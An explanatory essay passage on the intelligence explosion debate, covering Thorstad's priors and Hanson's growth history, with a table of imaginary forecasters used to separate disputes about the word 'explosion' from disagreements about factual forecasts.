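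The starting figure of 10% is only an illustration, and much of the remaining dispute is about what it should be. Thorstad calls the growth claims extraordinary, meaning that they are improbable before anyone looks at the specific evidence. In Hanson's history, economic growth has sped up enormously twice before, so another jump would not be unprecedented. But two jumps in roughly 12,000 years imply a rate of less than 2% per century, which is a poor guide to a century in which machines may take over research. How much higher the right figure is is hard to say, because it depends on the returns to AI research and on how quickly each round of improvement can follow the last.

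### Words and facts

One way to check whether a dispute is about a word is to drop the word and ask each side what level it expects in each year. The following table gives the answers of three imaginary forecasters, with the human level set at 1.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 30 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ben | 1 | 30 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Carla | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2 |

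Anna and Ben both forecast that machines will far surpass people within five years and that growth will eventually level off. Anna calls this an explosion because of the rapid gain, while Ben refuses to because the curve levels off. This disagreement leaves them nothing to investigate, since either could adopt the other's term without changing what they expect. Carla makes a different forecast, and measurements will show who was right.

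Some disputes, like Anna and Ben's, are about what counts as an explosion. These include whether a logistic curve can be one, whether a constant tenfold speed-up is one, and whether world population exploded. Modis and Kurzweil's dispute over how much growth remains is factual, as are the questions of whether intelligence could level off at an IQ of 210 and whether AI could double its abilities ten times in quick succession.

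The word "explosion" can still mislead when someone changes its meaning partway through an argument. An advocate might show that three years of AI progress will probably happen in one, call that an explosion, and then assume that machines will be as far above people as people are above mice. Three years of progress is a thousandfold increase in effective compute, and nobody knows how much intelligence that would add. A sceptic makes the opposite mistake by showing that growth must eventually level off and then assuming that machines will stay close to the human level. Growth could instead level off far higher, as Anna and Ben's curve does at a thousand times that level.
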